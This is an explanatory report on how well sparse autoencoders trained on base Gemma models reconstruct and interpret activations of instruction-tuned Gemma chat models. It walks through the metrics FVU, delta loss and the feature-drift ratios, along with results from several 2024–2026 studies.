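# Transfer of base-model sparse autoencoders to instruction-tuned Gemma models

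## Sparse autoencoders, Gemma's base and chat models, and how transfer is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks down the internal state of a larger one. It takes the list of numbers that a language model computes for a word or piece of a word, and approximates that list as a sum of a few directions from a learned set of many thousands. Researchers use SAEs because people can often name these directions. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announces a set of such tools, includes a direction that responds to text about online scams and fraudulent emails.

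Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of compute, so most people who want to use them download ones that somebody else trained. Each model in Gemma, Google's family of open language models, comes in two versions. The base model, which Google marks PT or gives no suffix, has only been pretrained and continues whatever text it receives. The chat model, marked IT, is the same model after instruction tuning, and it answers requests. Most questions that people use SAEs to study concern the chat model, such as why it refuses one request or why a trick prompt gets it to comply with another. But for Gemma 2 2B, Google trained SAEs for every layer of the base model and none for the chat model.

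Google advises using the base SAEs on Gemma 2 chat models. On the download page for its few chat SAEs, *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, it says it expects the base SAEs to be sufficient "in many cases". The question of transfer is whether directions learned from the base model still describe the chat model, and what they miss.

### The SAE equations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024), the residual stream holds 2,304 numbers per token in the 2B model, which has 26 layers, and 3,584 in the 9B model, which has 42. An activation, written $x$, is the vector of $n$ numbers for one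 token at one place in the network.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the paper on Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2, define the SAE in two steps. The encoder turns the activation into a list of $M$ strengths, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an activation:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

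Each of the $M$ columns of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in the model's activation space. A latent is one of these directions together with the rule for when it fires, and the dictionary is the full set of directions. $M$ is much larger than $n$. The smallest dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 latents for 2,304 activation dimensions, or about seven latents per dimension.

The encoder computes a provisional strength for every latent, and JumpReLU compares it with that latent's learned threshold $\theta_i$. Strengths above the threshold pass unchanged, and lower ones become zero. For example, with a threshold of 1, a strength of 0.7 becomes 0 and a strength of 3.2 stays 3.2. On a typical token, nearly all latents are zero.

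Training adjusts the weights, biases and cut-offs to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of latents that fired, multiplied by $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ makes the description sparser but less accurate. How strongly the latents fire does not affect this penalty. Earlier SAEs instead penalised the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty), which pushes the strengths towards zero.

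These equations apply to any vector of the right dimension. Instruction tuning doesn't change the dimension of the residual stream, so a base SAE runs on the chat model without modification. It can then fail in two ways. The chat model may use a direction that no column of $W_{dec}$ supplies. Or the decoder may have the direction, but the encoder and its thresholds, which were fitted to base activations, may leave the latent inactive when it should fire.

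### What instruction tuning changes

The 2B base model was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles, and the 9B model on 8 trillion. The *Gemma 2* report describes three stages after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate responses to prompts, with most of the responses written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains it to produce responses that people prefer, using scores from a reward model about ten times its size. Finally, the team averages the weights of several models from runs with different settings. These stages change the weights, so the base and chat models have different activations even on the same text.

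Instruction tuning also introduces a fixed format. Chat prompts contain template tokens, which are special tokens that mark where the user's and the model's turns begin and end. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* uses the example question "What is Cramer's Rule?". The chat model receives an opening marker, the word "user", a line break, the question, a closing marker and another line break. Then come a second opening marker, the word "model" and a final line break, after which the model begins its answer. It ends the answer with the closing marker and an end-of-sequence token. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 have no separate role for system instructions, so developers have to put them in the first user turn.

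The template matters for transfer because the base SAEs were trained on ordinary pretraining text, so they had little or no chance to learn directions for these markers. Lieberum and colleagues also note that activations on the tokens that open the user's turn have a much larger norm (length) than activations elsewhere, and they excluded those tokens when training their own chat SAEs.

### Which Gemma models have SAEs

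Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024, and the paper followed in August. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that producing them took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. This scale probably explains why the team did not train a full set of SAEs for the chat models once a base SAE seemed to do nearly as well.

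The suite covers the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of every layer in the 2B and 9B base models. The chat SAEs cover the residual stream of one model at three layers. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Version | Layers with residual-stream SAEs | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | base | all 26 | 16K and 65K; up to 1M at selected layers |
| Gemma 2 2B | chat | none | none |
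| Gemma 2 9B | base | all 42 | 16K and 131K; up to 1M at selected layers |
| Gemma 2 9B | chat | 9, 20, 31 | 16K and 131K |
| Gemma 2 27B | base | 10, 22, 34 | 131K |
| Gemma 2 27B | chat | none | none |
| Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | base and chat | all | 16K and 262K; up to 1M at four layers |

The last row is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released on 19 December 2025. It removes the mismatch for Gemma 3. In the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) train every base SAE in the suite further on chat data to produce a counterpart for the chat model. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists the greater focus on chat models among the main differences from the first release. For Gemma 4, Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing latents, hosts SAEs from an outside group, Decode Research.

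So the practical need to reuse a base model's SAE is greatest for Gemma 2. Transfer also matters scientifically, because measuring it helps us learn what instruction tuning does to a model's internal concepts.

### L0, FVU and delta loss

Tests of transfer rely on three numbers, and both Gemma Scope papers use them.

L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. If 40 latents fire on one token, 60 on the next and 80 on a third, L0 is 60. It measures how sparse the description is, not how accurate it is. An SAE can usually lower its error by letting more latents fire, so a fair comparison between a base SAE and a chat SAE needs about the same L0 for both. In *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google recommends Gemma 3 SAEs with an L0 between 30 and 60 for most tasks.

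The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activation. It divides the average squared error by the error one would make by always guessing the mean activation $\mu$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu \rVert_2^2}$$

If the squared error is 20 and the variance is 100, the FVU is 0.2, and the SAE accounts for 80% of the variance. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than guessing the mean. A poorly matched SAE can score above 1. Because errors are squared, very large activations have a large effect on the score. For example, one token with a squared error of 2,000 adds more to the total than 99 tokens with squared errors of 20 each. This is one reason to check whether a transfer result includes the template tokens.

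Delta loss measures how much the error harms the model's predictions. The experimenter runs the model up to the layer in question, replaces each activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and runs the remaining layers. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and delta loss is the increase in loss caused by the replacement. If that probability falls from 0.50 with the real activation to 0.45 with the reconstruction, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.80, a delta loss of about 0.11. The published figure is the average over many tokens.

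Lieberum and colleagues use delta loss as their primary measure of accuracy and FVU as a secondary one, though they acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality. Unless they state otherwise, they compute their scores on text like the pretraining data. The standard scores for a base SAE therefore show how well it works on the base model with that kind of text, but don't indicate how well it will work on conversations.

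### Why FVU and delta loss can disagree

FVU weights errors in all directions equally, but some directions affect the model's output more than others. Suppose the activations have a variance of 99 along one direction that has no effect on the next token and a variance of 1 along another that determines it. An SAE that reconstructs the first direction perfectly and loses the second has an excellent FVU of 0.01 but ruins the prediction. An SAE that does the reverse has a poor FVU of 0.99 and a delta loss of zero.

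Real models show milder versions of this. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) studied the direction along which activations vary most just before layer 10 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. At every position except the first, they replaced the component along that direction with one from an unrelated text. This hardly changed the model's output. The KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two sets of predicted probabilities, was 0.01, the lowest of the 30 directions with the most variance. An SAE trained on squared error still reproduced the direction faithfully. The result is a little less striking because much of the variance in that direction comes from extreme values at the first position, which the researchers didn't replace.

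Their comparison at layer 6 is harder to discount. One SAE, trained in the usual way to copy activations, produced reconstructions that were on average 92% as long as the originals and raised the loss by 0.145. Another, trained to preserve the model's output, produced reconstructions only 31% as long as the originals but raised the loss by 0.144. The model rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so an error of scale can give a very poor FVU with little effect on the output.

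Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same FVU for SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but consistently higher delta loss on the residual stream. They suggest this is because everything the earlier layers pass on has to go through the residual stream, while a single attention or MLP output adds only a small amount to it. When they applied base SAEs to the 9B chat model, transfer looked better by delta loss than by FVU.

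In work on chat behaviour, a low delta loss can be misleading because it is an average over tokens. If an SAE misses a concept that matters on one token in a thousand, and the loss on that token rises by 2 units, the average rises by only 0.002. The start of a refusal could be such a token.

### Rebuilding activations and keeping their meaning

All three measures test only whether the base-model autoencoder can reconstruct the chat model's activations. Anyone using the latents to interpret the chat model also needs to know whether each latent still means what it meant in the base model.

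A base SAE can reconstruct the chat model's activations well even if its latents don match the chat model's concepts. The dictionary has several latents for each dimension of the activation, so many combinations of latents add up to nearly the same vector. Suppose instruction tuning gave the chat model a new concept, "a request I should decline", whose direction lay halfway between those of two old latents, one for crime and one for apologies. The base SAE could reconstruct the activation almost perfectly by firing both. FVU and delta loss would look fine, but someone reading the latents would see crime and apologies instead of the new concept.

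The reverse can also happen. Every base-model latent may keep its meaning while the chat model adds something that the dictionary lacks. The labels are then reliable but incomplete, and the missing part appears in the reconstruction error.

Researchers have to examine the latents themselves to learn whether they mean the same thing in the base and chat models. They can feed both models the same text and compare the tokens on which a latent fires, or train a single dictionary on both models (a crosscoder) to find the directions they share. They can also add a latent's direction to the chat model's activations and check whether its answers change as expected from the latent's label.

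## Reconstruction tests from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2

In July 2024, the same month Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, four researchers published transfer tests on three pairs of base and chat models. Two of them had also worked on Gemma Scope. They wanted to know whether existing SAEs still work after a model is fine-tuned or whether each new version needs its own set. The models are old now, but the later tests on Gemma 2 use much the same method, and the July tests include a clear failure in the first generation of Gemma.

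### Three model pairs in July 2024

The three pairs were the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 1 2B. For each pair, the researchers trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, both on the residual stream at the same middle layer (16 in Mistral, 13 in Qwen and 9 in Gemma). They used text from the Pile, a large public collection of documents, for all the SAEs, so even the chat SAEs were trained on the chat model's activations on ordinary documents rather than conversations.

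The researchers then ran both SAEs on the chat model, using 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the Pile without the chat template. The last column shows explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU, so 60.9% means an FVU of 0.391.

| Chat model | SAE | L0 | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | base | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | chat | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
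| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | base | 18 | 2.99 | 3.23 | 59.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | chat | 27 | 2.99 | 3.42 | 76.1% |
| Gemma 1 2B IT | base | 219 | 3.13 | 10.12 | −1,499% |
| Gemma 1 2B IT | chat | 60 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 79.1% |

On Mistral, the base SAE raised the loss by 0.10 and the chat SAE by 0.08, a very small difference. The reconstructions differed more. The base SAE used 25% more latents per token but left 39.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 30.8% for the chat SAE. The gap would probably be wider if both used the same number of latents per token.

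On Qwen, the chat SAE explained much more of the variance, but the base SAE raised the loss less, by 0.24 compared with 0.43. A possible reason, which the researchers didn't test, is that instruction tuning had made Qwen worse at predicting documents. The base model's loss on the Pile was 2.29, and the chat model's was 2.99. A base SAE that fails to reconstruct what tuning added may push the activations back towards the base model's, which would improve predictions on documents. If so, a base SAE can score well on delta loss for documents because it loses something specific to the chat model.

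The researchers' main measure was the share of the loss that an SAE recovers, compared with replacing the activation with zeros. Zeros raise the loss of Mistral's chat model from 1.70 to 10.37. The base SAE brings it back to 1.80, so it recovers 8.57 of the 8.67 units, or 98.85%. The chat SAE recovers 99.01%. These percentages make both SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the earlier layers computed, and even a fairly bad SAE can do much better than that. Qwen's base SAE raised the loss of its own base model by 0.36 and still scored 96.6%. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison with zeros is unrealistic.

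They also tested the SAEs on responses that Mistral's chat model wrote to about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of instructions for training chat models. On the response tokens, the base SAE raised the loss from 0.16 to 0.49, and the chat SAE raised it to 0.46. The starting loss is low because the model generated the responses by always choosing its most probable next token. Explained variance was 49.7% for the base SAE and 54.4% for the chat SAE. Both did worse on responses than on documents, and the chat SAE's performance fell more. Some of the difficulty with chat text therefore comes from an SAE's training data, and affects SAEs for either model.

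### Tokens with very large activations

The figures in the table exclude tokens whose activations have a norm far above average, because an SAE from one model reconstructs these activations very badly in the other. The researchers set a cut-off for each model and removed every token above it, between 0.05% and 0.22% of tokens. In both Gemma models, all the removed tokens were start tokens, the special token that comes before each text. In Mistral's chat model, 53% were start tokens and 46% were line breaks.

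Including these tokens lowered the variance that the base SAE explained in Mistral's chat model from 60.9% to 32.2% and made the average squared error more than 500 times as large. On Qwen, explained variance fell from 59.2% to −160%, and the increase in loss went from 0.24 to 0.70. The chat SAE's increase stayed at 0.43, so including fewer than 0.2% of the tokens made the base SAE look worse than the chat SAE on Qwen instead of better.

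A bad reconstruction of the start token can also raise the loss on later tokens, because attention carries the error to them. Brief further training on the chat model's activations largely solved the problem for Mistral and Qwen.

Leaving out one token in 500 is easy to defend when the test text consists of long documents. Leaving out tokens with very large activations is harder to defend for conversations, because in Gemma 2 the three tokens that open each user turn have them too. In an exchange of 100 tokens, those three and the start token would make up 4% of the text.

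### Why transfer failed on Gemma 1 2B

The researchers had already removed outlier tokens, so these don't explain the Gemma result. An explained variance of −1,499% means that the squared error was about 16 times the variance. The loss of 10.12 is not far below the 12.45 that results from replacing the activation with zeros. On responses to the Alpaca instructions, the base SAE raised the loss from 0.32 to 19.45, whereas zeros would have raised it only to 12.73.

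The chat SAE, however, worked well on the chat model, raising the loss on documents by only 0.06 and explaining 79.1% of the variance. The base SAE's poor fit was therefore not due to the chat model's activations being unusually hard to describe as a sum of directions. The chat SAE didn't fit the base model either. On an average token, 6,928 of its latents fired, about a fifth of the dictionary, and the loss reached 98.30.

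The researchers' explanation is that instruction tuning changed Gemma 1 2B much more than it changed the other models. A member of the Gemma Scope team had compared the weights of base and chat models and found an unusually large difference in this pair. A latent's encoder detects one fixed direction, and the weights of the earlier layers determine which direction represents a concept. If tuning changes those weights enough, the same concept can have a different direction at layer 9, and the encoder will fail to detect it or will register it as something else.

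That account is plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing a few models that also differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to fine-tune one model by different amounts and see at what point the SAE stops working.

A later course project by three other researchers supports the finding. They applied another group's base SAE for Gemma 1 2B (layer 6, 16,384 latents) to a version of the model that a user had fine-tuned to write Python code. On the base model, the SAE explained 97% of the variance and raised the loss by 0.51. On the code model, its squared error was about 11 times the variance, and it raised the loss by 4.21, from 3.29 to 7.50. In a similar test on a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics, the loss rose by only 0.16.

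The code model started from Gemma's chat version, so it had gone through two rounds of tuning. The experiment doesn't show how much damage each round did, but it does suggest a quick check to run before reusing an SAE. The researchers fed the same text to each base model and its fine-tuned version and measured the cosine similarity of the activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was close to 1 for Mistral and averaged 0.66 for Gemma.

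### Gemma 2 9B

Transfer worked much better in Gemma 2. The Gemma Scope team used the 9B chat model to generate 1,024 responses to a sample of the prompts Google had used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier and larger model. They sampled at temperature 1, drawing each token according to its probability. Then they replaced the activations on the response tokens with reconstructions from base SAEs in one set of runs and from chat SAEs in the other.

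The base SAEs raised the loss by almost as little as the chat SAEs did. The gap in FVU was larger, and by that measure the team called the base SAEs only "somewhat faithful". They suggest that instruction tuning mainly re-weights concepts the base model already has, and adds some new ones that matter less for predicting the next token. They plotted both comparisons but gave no single number for either gap, so "almost as little" is an estimate from the curves.

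The team tested whether the FVU gap arises just because the chat model's activations are longer or shorter than the base model's. They rescaled the chat activations to match the base model's average norm before applying the SAEs. Fewer latents fired, but the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy became very slightly worse, so a uniform difference in scale can't account for the gap.

The Gemma Scope team also replaced activations on user prompts, where the base SAEs sometimes lowered the loss. Similarly, in the July tests, the base SAE lowered Qwen's loss on user prompts from 4.20 to 3.69. The team attributes its result to instruction tuning, which trains the model to produce good responses, not to predict what users will write, so its predictions on prompts start out poor and a change can improve them. But a perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a fall in loss is as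 much a sign of error as a rise. Delta loss on user prompts is therefore a poor measure of SAE quality.

The chat SAEs in this comparison were a weaker standard than their name suggests, because the team trained them on the same pretraining documents as the base SAEs, with Gemma's chat template placed around each document. Like the chat SAEs of July 2024, they learned from the chat model's activations but not from real conversations. A small gap between the two kinds of SAE means that a base SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations almost as well as one trained on that model, but it doesn't show how much better an SAE trained on conversations would be. The team left multi-turn conversations, and prompts aimed at particular behaviours, to future work.

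### Gemma 2 2B

Gemma Scope has no SAEs trained on the 2B chat model, so the team could only measure how well the base SAEs reconstruct its activations on user prompts. They concluded from the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) that the base SAEs transfer well. But without a chat SAE for comparison, they couldn't tell how much of the remaining error one would remove.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) ran a second test in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. They wanted to suppress knowledge of biological weapons in Gemma 2's 2B chat model, and used base SAEs because those were the only ones available. To check that this was reasonable, they replaced activations with reconstructions in both the base and chat models, over 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The loss rose by 0.8631 in the base model and 0.8860 in the chat model,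 and they concluded that the SAE transfers.

The two loss increases differ by less than 3%, so the Gemma SAE worked about as well on the chat model as on the base model, but it wasn't very good on either. An increase of 0.86 means that the probability of the correct next token fell to a geometric average of about 42% of its original value. Mistral's base SAE increased its chat model's loss by only 0.10.

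The cause of the high loss is unclear. Farrell and colleagues don't specify which SAE they used for this check, though their main experiments used one at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 59. They also don't say whether they left out the start token. If they included it and the SAE reconstructed it badly, that could explain part of the increase. The test used web pages, so it doesn't measure how the SAE performs on conversations.

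### Separating the cost of new text from the cost of a new model

Using a base SAE to study a chatbot changes both the model that produces the activations and the text, which consists of conversations instead of documents. The 2024 tests couldn't fully separate the effects of these two changes. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to do so.

They studied six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two Llama models (3B and 8B), and two Qwen2.5 models (3B and 7B). In each they chose an early, a middle and a late layer, which were layers 10, 15 and 17 in Gemma 2 2B and layers 15, 24 and 29 in Gemma 2 9B. They trained their own base SAEs with 65,536 latents instead of using Gemma Scope. The training data was 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned-up collection of web pages, books and code.

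These SAEs use TopK, which keeps the 100 strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the limit is the same whichever model the activations come from. This avoids a problem with the Mistral comparison, where the base SAE used more latents than the chat SAE.

Galichin and colleagues then measured FVU in three settings. They first ran the base model on SlimPajama, under conditions similar to the SAE's training. Next they ran the base model on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Finally, they ran the chat model on the same conversations.

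Changing the text from documents to conversations raised the FVU by about 5%. Changing from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%, for a total of 7 to 8%. So about two thirds of the increase occurs even in the base model, because conversations differ from the documents the SAE was trained on.

The researchers don't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If the FVU starts at 0.20, an increase of 5 percentage points takes it to 0.25, while a relative increase of 5% takes it only to 0.21. Percentage points seem the more natural reading, because FVU is itself a fraction of the variance. The total increase in this example would then be 0.07 to 0.08, more than a third of the original error. It would hardly matter if the figures are relative.

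The researchers also didn't test the chat model on ordinary documents, so they measured the effect of changing the model only on conversations. The effect may be smaller on documents, where what the chat model learned in tuning is less relevant. Their percentages summarise six models from three families, and they don't give separate figures for Gemma.

The two Qwen models lost very little in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make its base and chat versions more alike. That is a good reason to expect a small loss from changing the model, but a weaker explanation for the small loss from changing the text, because the Qwen SAEs were trained on SlimPajama like all the others.

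For comparison, the researchers trained chat SAEs on the chat models' activations on conversations. The base SAEs' FVU was about 9% higher. This comparison is stricter than Gemma Scope's because the chat SAEs were trained on both the right model and the right kind of text. The true gap may well be larger, since the chat SAEs were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter of what the base SAEs had, and would probably have reconstructed the activations better with equal training.

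The 2024 and 2026 results are more consistent than they first seem. The Gemma Scope team found a small difference between base and chat SAEs when both were trained on documents. Galichin and colleagues found a more noticeable difference when the chat SAEs were trained on conversations, and they traced most of the base SAEs' loss of accuracy to the text. When a base SAE is used on Gemma 2, the unfamiliar text therefore seems to be a bigger problem than the unfamiliar model.

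### Gemma 3 and other recent models

There is less direct evidence for Gemma 3. McDougall and colleagues cite the July 2024 transfer tests as support for starting each chat SAE from the matching base SAE. But they evaluate their SAEs mostly on pretraining text, and don't report how well a base SAE performs on the chat model before the extra training. Few users of Gemma 3 need that measurement, because chat SAEs are available for every layer, but it would show whether transfer improved after Gemma 2.

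The closest published test on Gemma 3 concerns pruning, which makes a model smaller or faster by setting some of its weights to zero. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's SAEs to pruned versions of two models. It used magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and Wanda, which also considers the size of each weight's inputs.

| Model | Pruning | Weights removed | FVU | L0 |
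|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 0% | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda | 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | magnitude | 30% | 0.024 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | magnitude | 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 0% | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda | 30% | 0.283 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | magnitude | 30% | 0.369 | 52.9 |

The pruning results are relevant to the explanation for Gemma 1's failure, although pruning, unlike instruction tuning, gives the model no new behaviour to represent. On Gemma 3, removing half of the weights with Wanda harmed the SAE no more than removing 30% by magnitude. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor predictor of whether an SAE will transfer, and which weights change also matters.

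The two models' scores also show why comparing FVU between models is risky. The Gemma 3 SAE explains 98.9% of the variance with about 11 latents per token, while the Gemma 2 SAE explains 73.3% with 89. The Gemma 3 SAE may be better, but such a large difference could also arise if a few very large, predictable activations made up most of the variance in Gemma 3. An SAE that reproduced those activations would score well even if it reconstructed the rest poorly.

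Outside Gemma, two studies from 2026 suggest that transfer is weakest in the last layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens step by step instead of writing from left to right. The study trained base and chat SAEs with identical settings and inserted both into the instruction-tuned model. The two performed almost identically at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but not at the deepest layer tested.

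The other study concerns Qwen3-1.7B. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the researchers applied a base SAE to the chat model after its last layer, on 549 prompts that the model had refused or answered wrongly. The SAE explained 50% of the variance, which they call marginal. They don't report its score at that point in the base model, so it may have been mediocre there too. The prompts were also not a representative sample.

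No one seems to have shown the same pattern in Gemma 2. The Gemma Scope chat SAEs for the 9B model stop at layer 31 of 42, and Galichin and colleagues tested no layer after 29 in that model. Both comparisons would therefore have missed a problem in Gemma 2's later layers.

### What a good reconstruction score leaves open

The Qwen3 researchers first measured an explained variance of 82%, but they later found that they had taken the activations from four layers before the one the SAE was trained on. At the correct layer, the explained variance was 50%. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well at a layer it wasn't trained on, so a high score on a chat model is weak evidence that the SAE's latents mean the same thing there as in the base model.

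Some latents can remain useful even when the overall reconstruction score is terrible. In the code-tuned version of Gemma 1 2B, where reconstruction failed completely, the three researchers ran the same text through the base model and the code model and correlated the activation strengths of each of 1,000 latents across tokens. The average correlation was 0.39, but about 10% of the latents had correlations above 0.8, so they still fired on much the same tokens. In the mathematics version of Mistral, the average was 0.96. A single score for the whole dictionary doesn't show the variation among latents, so someone who wants to use a particular latent needs to check that latent.

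Interventions can provide such a check. Farrell and colleagues picked latents from the base SAE that fired often on texts about biological weapons and rarely on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these latents fired in Gemma 2's 2B chat model, they set its strength to a negative number, which pushes the activation away from the latent's direction. The model got many biology questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Pushing along the directions of randomly chosen latents at the same moments had a much weaker effect. The biology directions still affected the chat model's answers, even though the SAE's effect on the loss had been large.

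Concepts that appear only in chat may be rare, and failing to reconstruct a rare concept can have little effect on either FVU or delta loss. If tuning adds a concept that is active on 1% of tokens and accounts for a tenth of the variance on those tokens, a base SAE that misses it completely has an FVU only about 0.001 higher. That increase is far too small to notice next to the other differences between a base SAE and a chat SAE.

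The choice of tokens can hide such a concept entirely. Galichin and colleagues looked for the direction behind refusals in Gemma 2 2B using activations from the last token of the template, just before the model begins its answer. This token occurs only once in each exchange, and tests on web pages or on only the words of the response leave it out.

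## Which latents fire in the base model and which in the chat model

A base SAE may work on a chat model because instruction tuning barely changes the activations, in which case the latents' labels from the base model carry over. Or instruction tuning may change the activations a good deal, but in ways that the SAE's existing directions can still describe. A latent may then fire in new situations, and its old label could be misleading.

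*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), which reports the July 2024 tests, interprets its results as a sign that base and chat activations are often very similar. It leaves for future work a count of how many features stay the same, change, appear or disappear.

A month later, Lieberum and colleagues suggested instead that tuning mainly re-weights the base model's features. If a base SAE missed one of the few new chat features, this would always raise the FVU, but would raise the loss only if the feature affected the next token. That would explain why their base SAEs did better on loss. This was speculation, and they didn't compare individual latents in the two models.

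### Feature drift

Galichin and colleagues tested the idea in a Findings of EACL 2026 paper. They define feature drift as systematic changes in when, and how strongly, existing features activate. For example, a latent that fires on apologies in letters in the base model might also fire on dangerous requests in the chat model. Their claim is stronger than Gemma Scope's, because they argue that tuning recombines existing concepts instead of learning new ones. In their conclusion, they more cautiously call drift a more complete, but not exhaustive, account of fine-tuning.

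They first checked whether the base and chat models have similar activations. They ran both versions of their six models on the same 10 million tokens of SlimPajama and compared the two activations for each token. Across the six models, the median share of tokens with a cosine similarity below 0.9 was 13.0% in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle layers and 12.7% in the late layers.

So similarity can't be the whole explanation, but it accounts for most tokens. On ordinary documents, more than four in five tokens had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. The researchers didn't report the share for conversations, where tuning probably has a larger effect.

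They then studied only the tokens below 0.9, using two ratios. The Explained Ratio (ER) compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the chat and base activations:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{chat},\ \mathrm{SAE}(x_{chat}))}{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{chat},\ x_{base})}$$

MSE is the mean squared error. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and a token's activation was (10, 0) in the base model and (8, 6) in the chat model. Their cosine is 0.8, so the token is in the sample. The squared distance between them is 4 + 36 = 40. If the SAE reconstructs the chat activation as (6, 2), its squared error is 4 + 16 = 20, so the ER is 20/40 = 0.5. A ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is.

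The Intersection Ratio (IR) compares the sets of latents that fire on the same token in the two models, $f_{base}$ and $f_{chat}$. It divides the number of latents in both sets by the number in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|f_{base} \cap f_{chat}|}{|f_{base} \cup f_{chat}|}$$

If latents 3, 8, 15 and 21 fire in the base model and latents 8, 15, 30 and 42 fire in the chat model, two latents are in both sets and six are in at least one, so the IR is 2/6, or 0.33. The IR ranges from 0 for sets with no latents in common to 1 for identical sets.

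Across the models and layers, the ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and the IR from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents firing on each token, an IR of 0.1 means about 18 of them are the same in both models, and an IR of 0.5 means about 67 are. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the base SAE describes the changed activations well, but with different latents.

### What the two ratios can show

The ER results make it unlikely that the SAE simply turns chat activations back into base ones. But a ratio below 1 is fairly easy to get, because the researchers selected tokens on which the two activations are far apart. For activations of equal length, the squared distance between them is 20% of their squared length at a cosine of 0.9 and 80% at a cosine of 0.6. An SAE whose squared error is always 20% of the squared length would therefore have a ratio of 1 at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.25 at a cosine of 0.6, though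 it reconstructs both equally well.

The ER is also consistent with the chat model having new features. At an ER of 0.3 to 0.7, the SAE's error is still a large fraction of the change that tuning made. Some of that error would occur on the base model too, since no SAE is perfect. To separate out that part, one would have to compare the SAE's error on the base and chat activations of the same tokens.

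The IR is harder to interpret, because a low value could mean that the SAE reconstructs the chat activations badly and activates more or less arbitrary latents. Galichin and colleagues address this with their FVU results, which show that the SAE is only modestly less accurate on the chat model. Different prompt formats can't explain the low values, because both models received identical plain text.

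The paper doesn't address how much the set of active latents would vary from small changes in the activation alone. The latent in 100th place may be only slightly stronger than the one in 101st, which doesn't fire. If a tiny change in the activation replaced the ten weakest latents with ten others, the IR would already be 90/110, or 0.82. Large dictionaries make this worse because some of their latents probably have nearly the same direction and meaning, and the IR counts a switch between two of them as a full change.

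A useful baseline would be to rotate base activations in random directions until their cosine with the originals matched that of the real pairs, then recompute the IR. If random changes also gave 0.1 to 0.5, the low overlap would be expected from a shift of that size and wouldn't show that tuning had systematically given old latents new uses.

### How sensitive latents are to small changes

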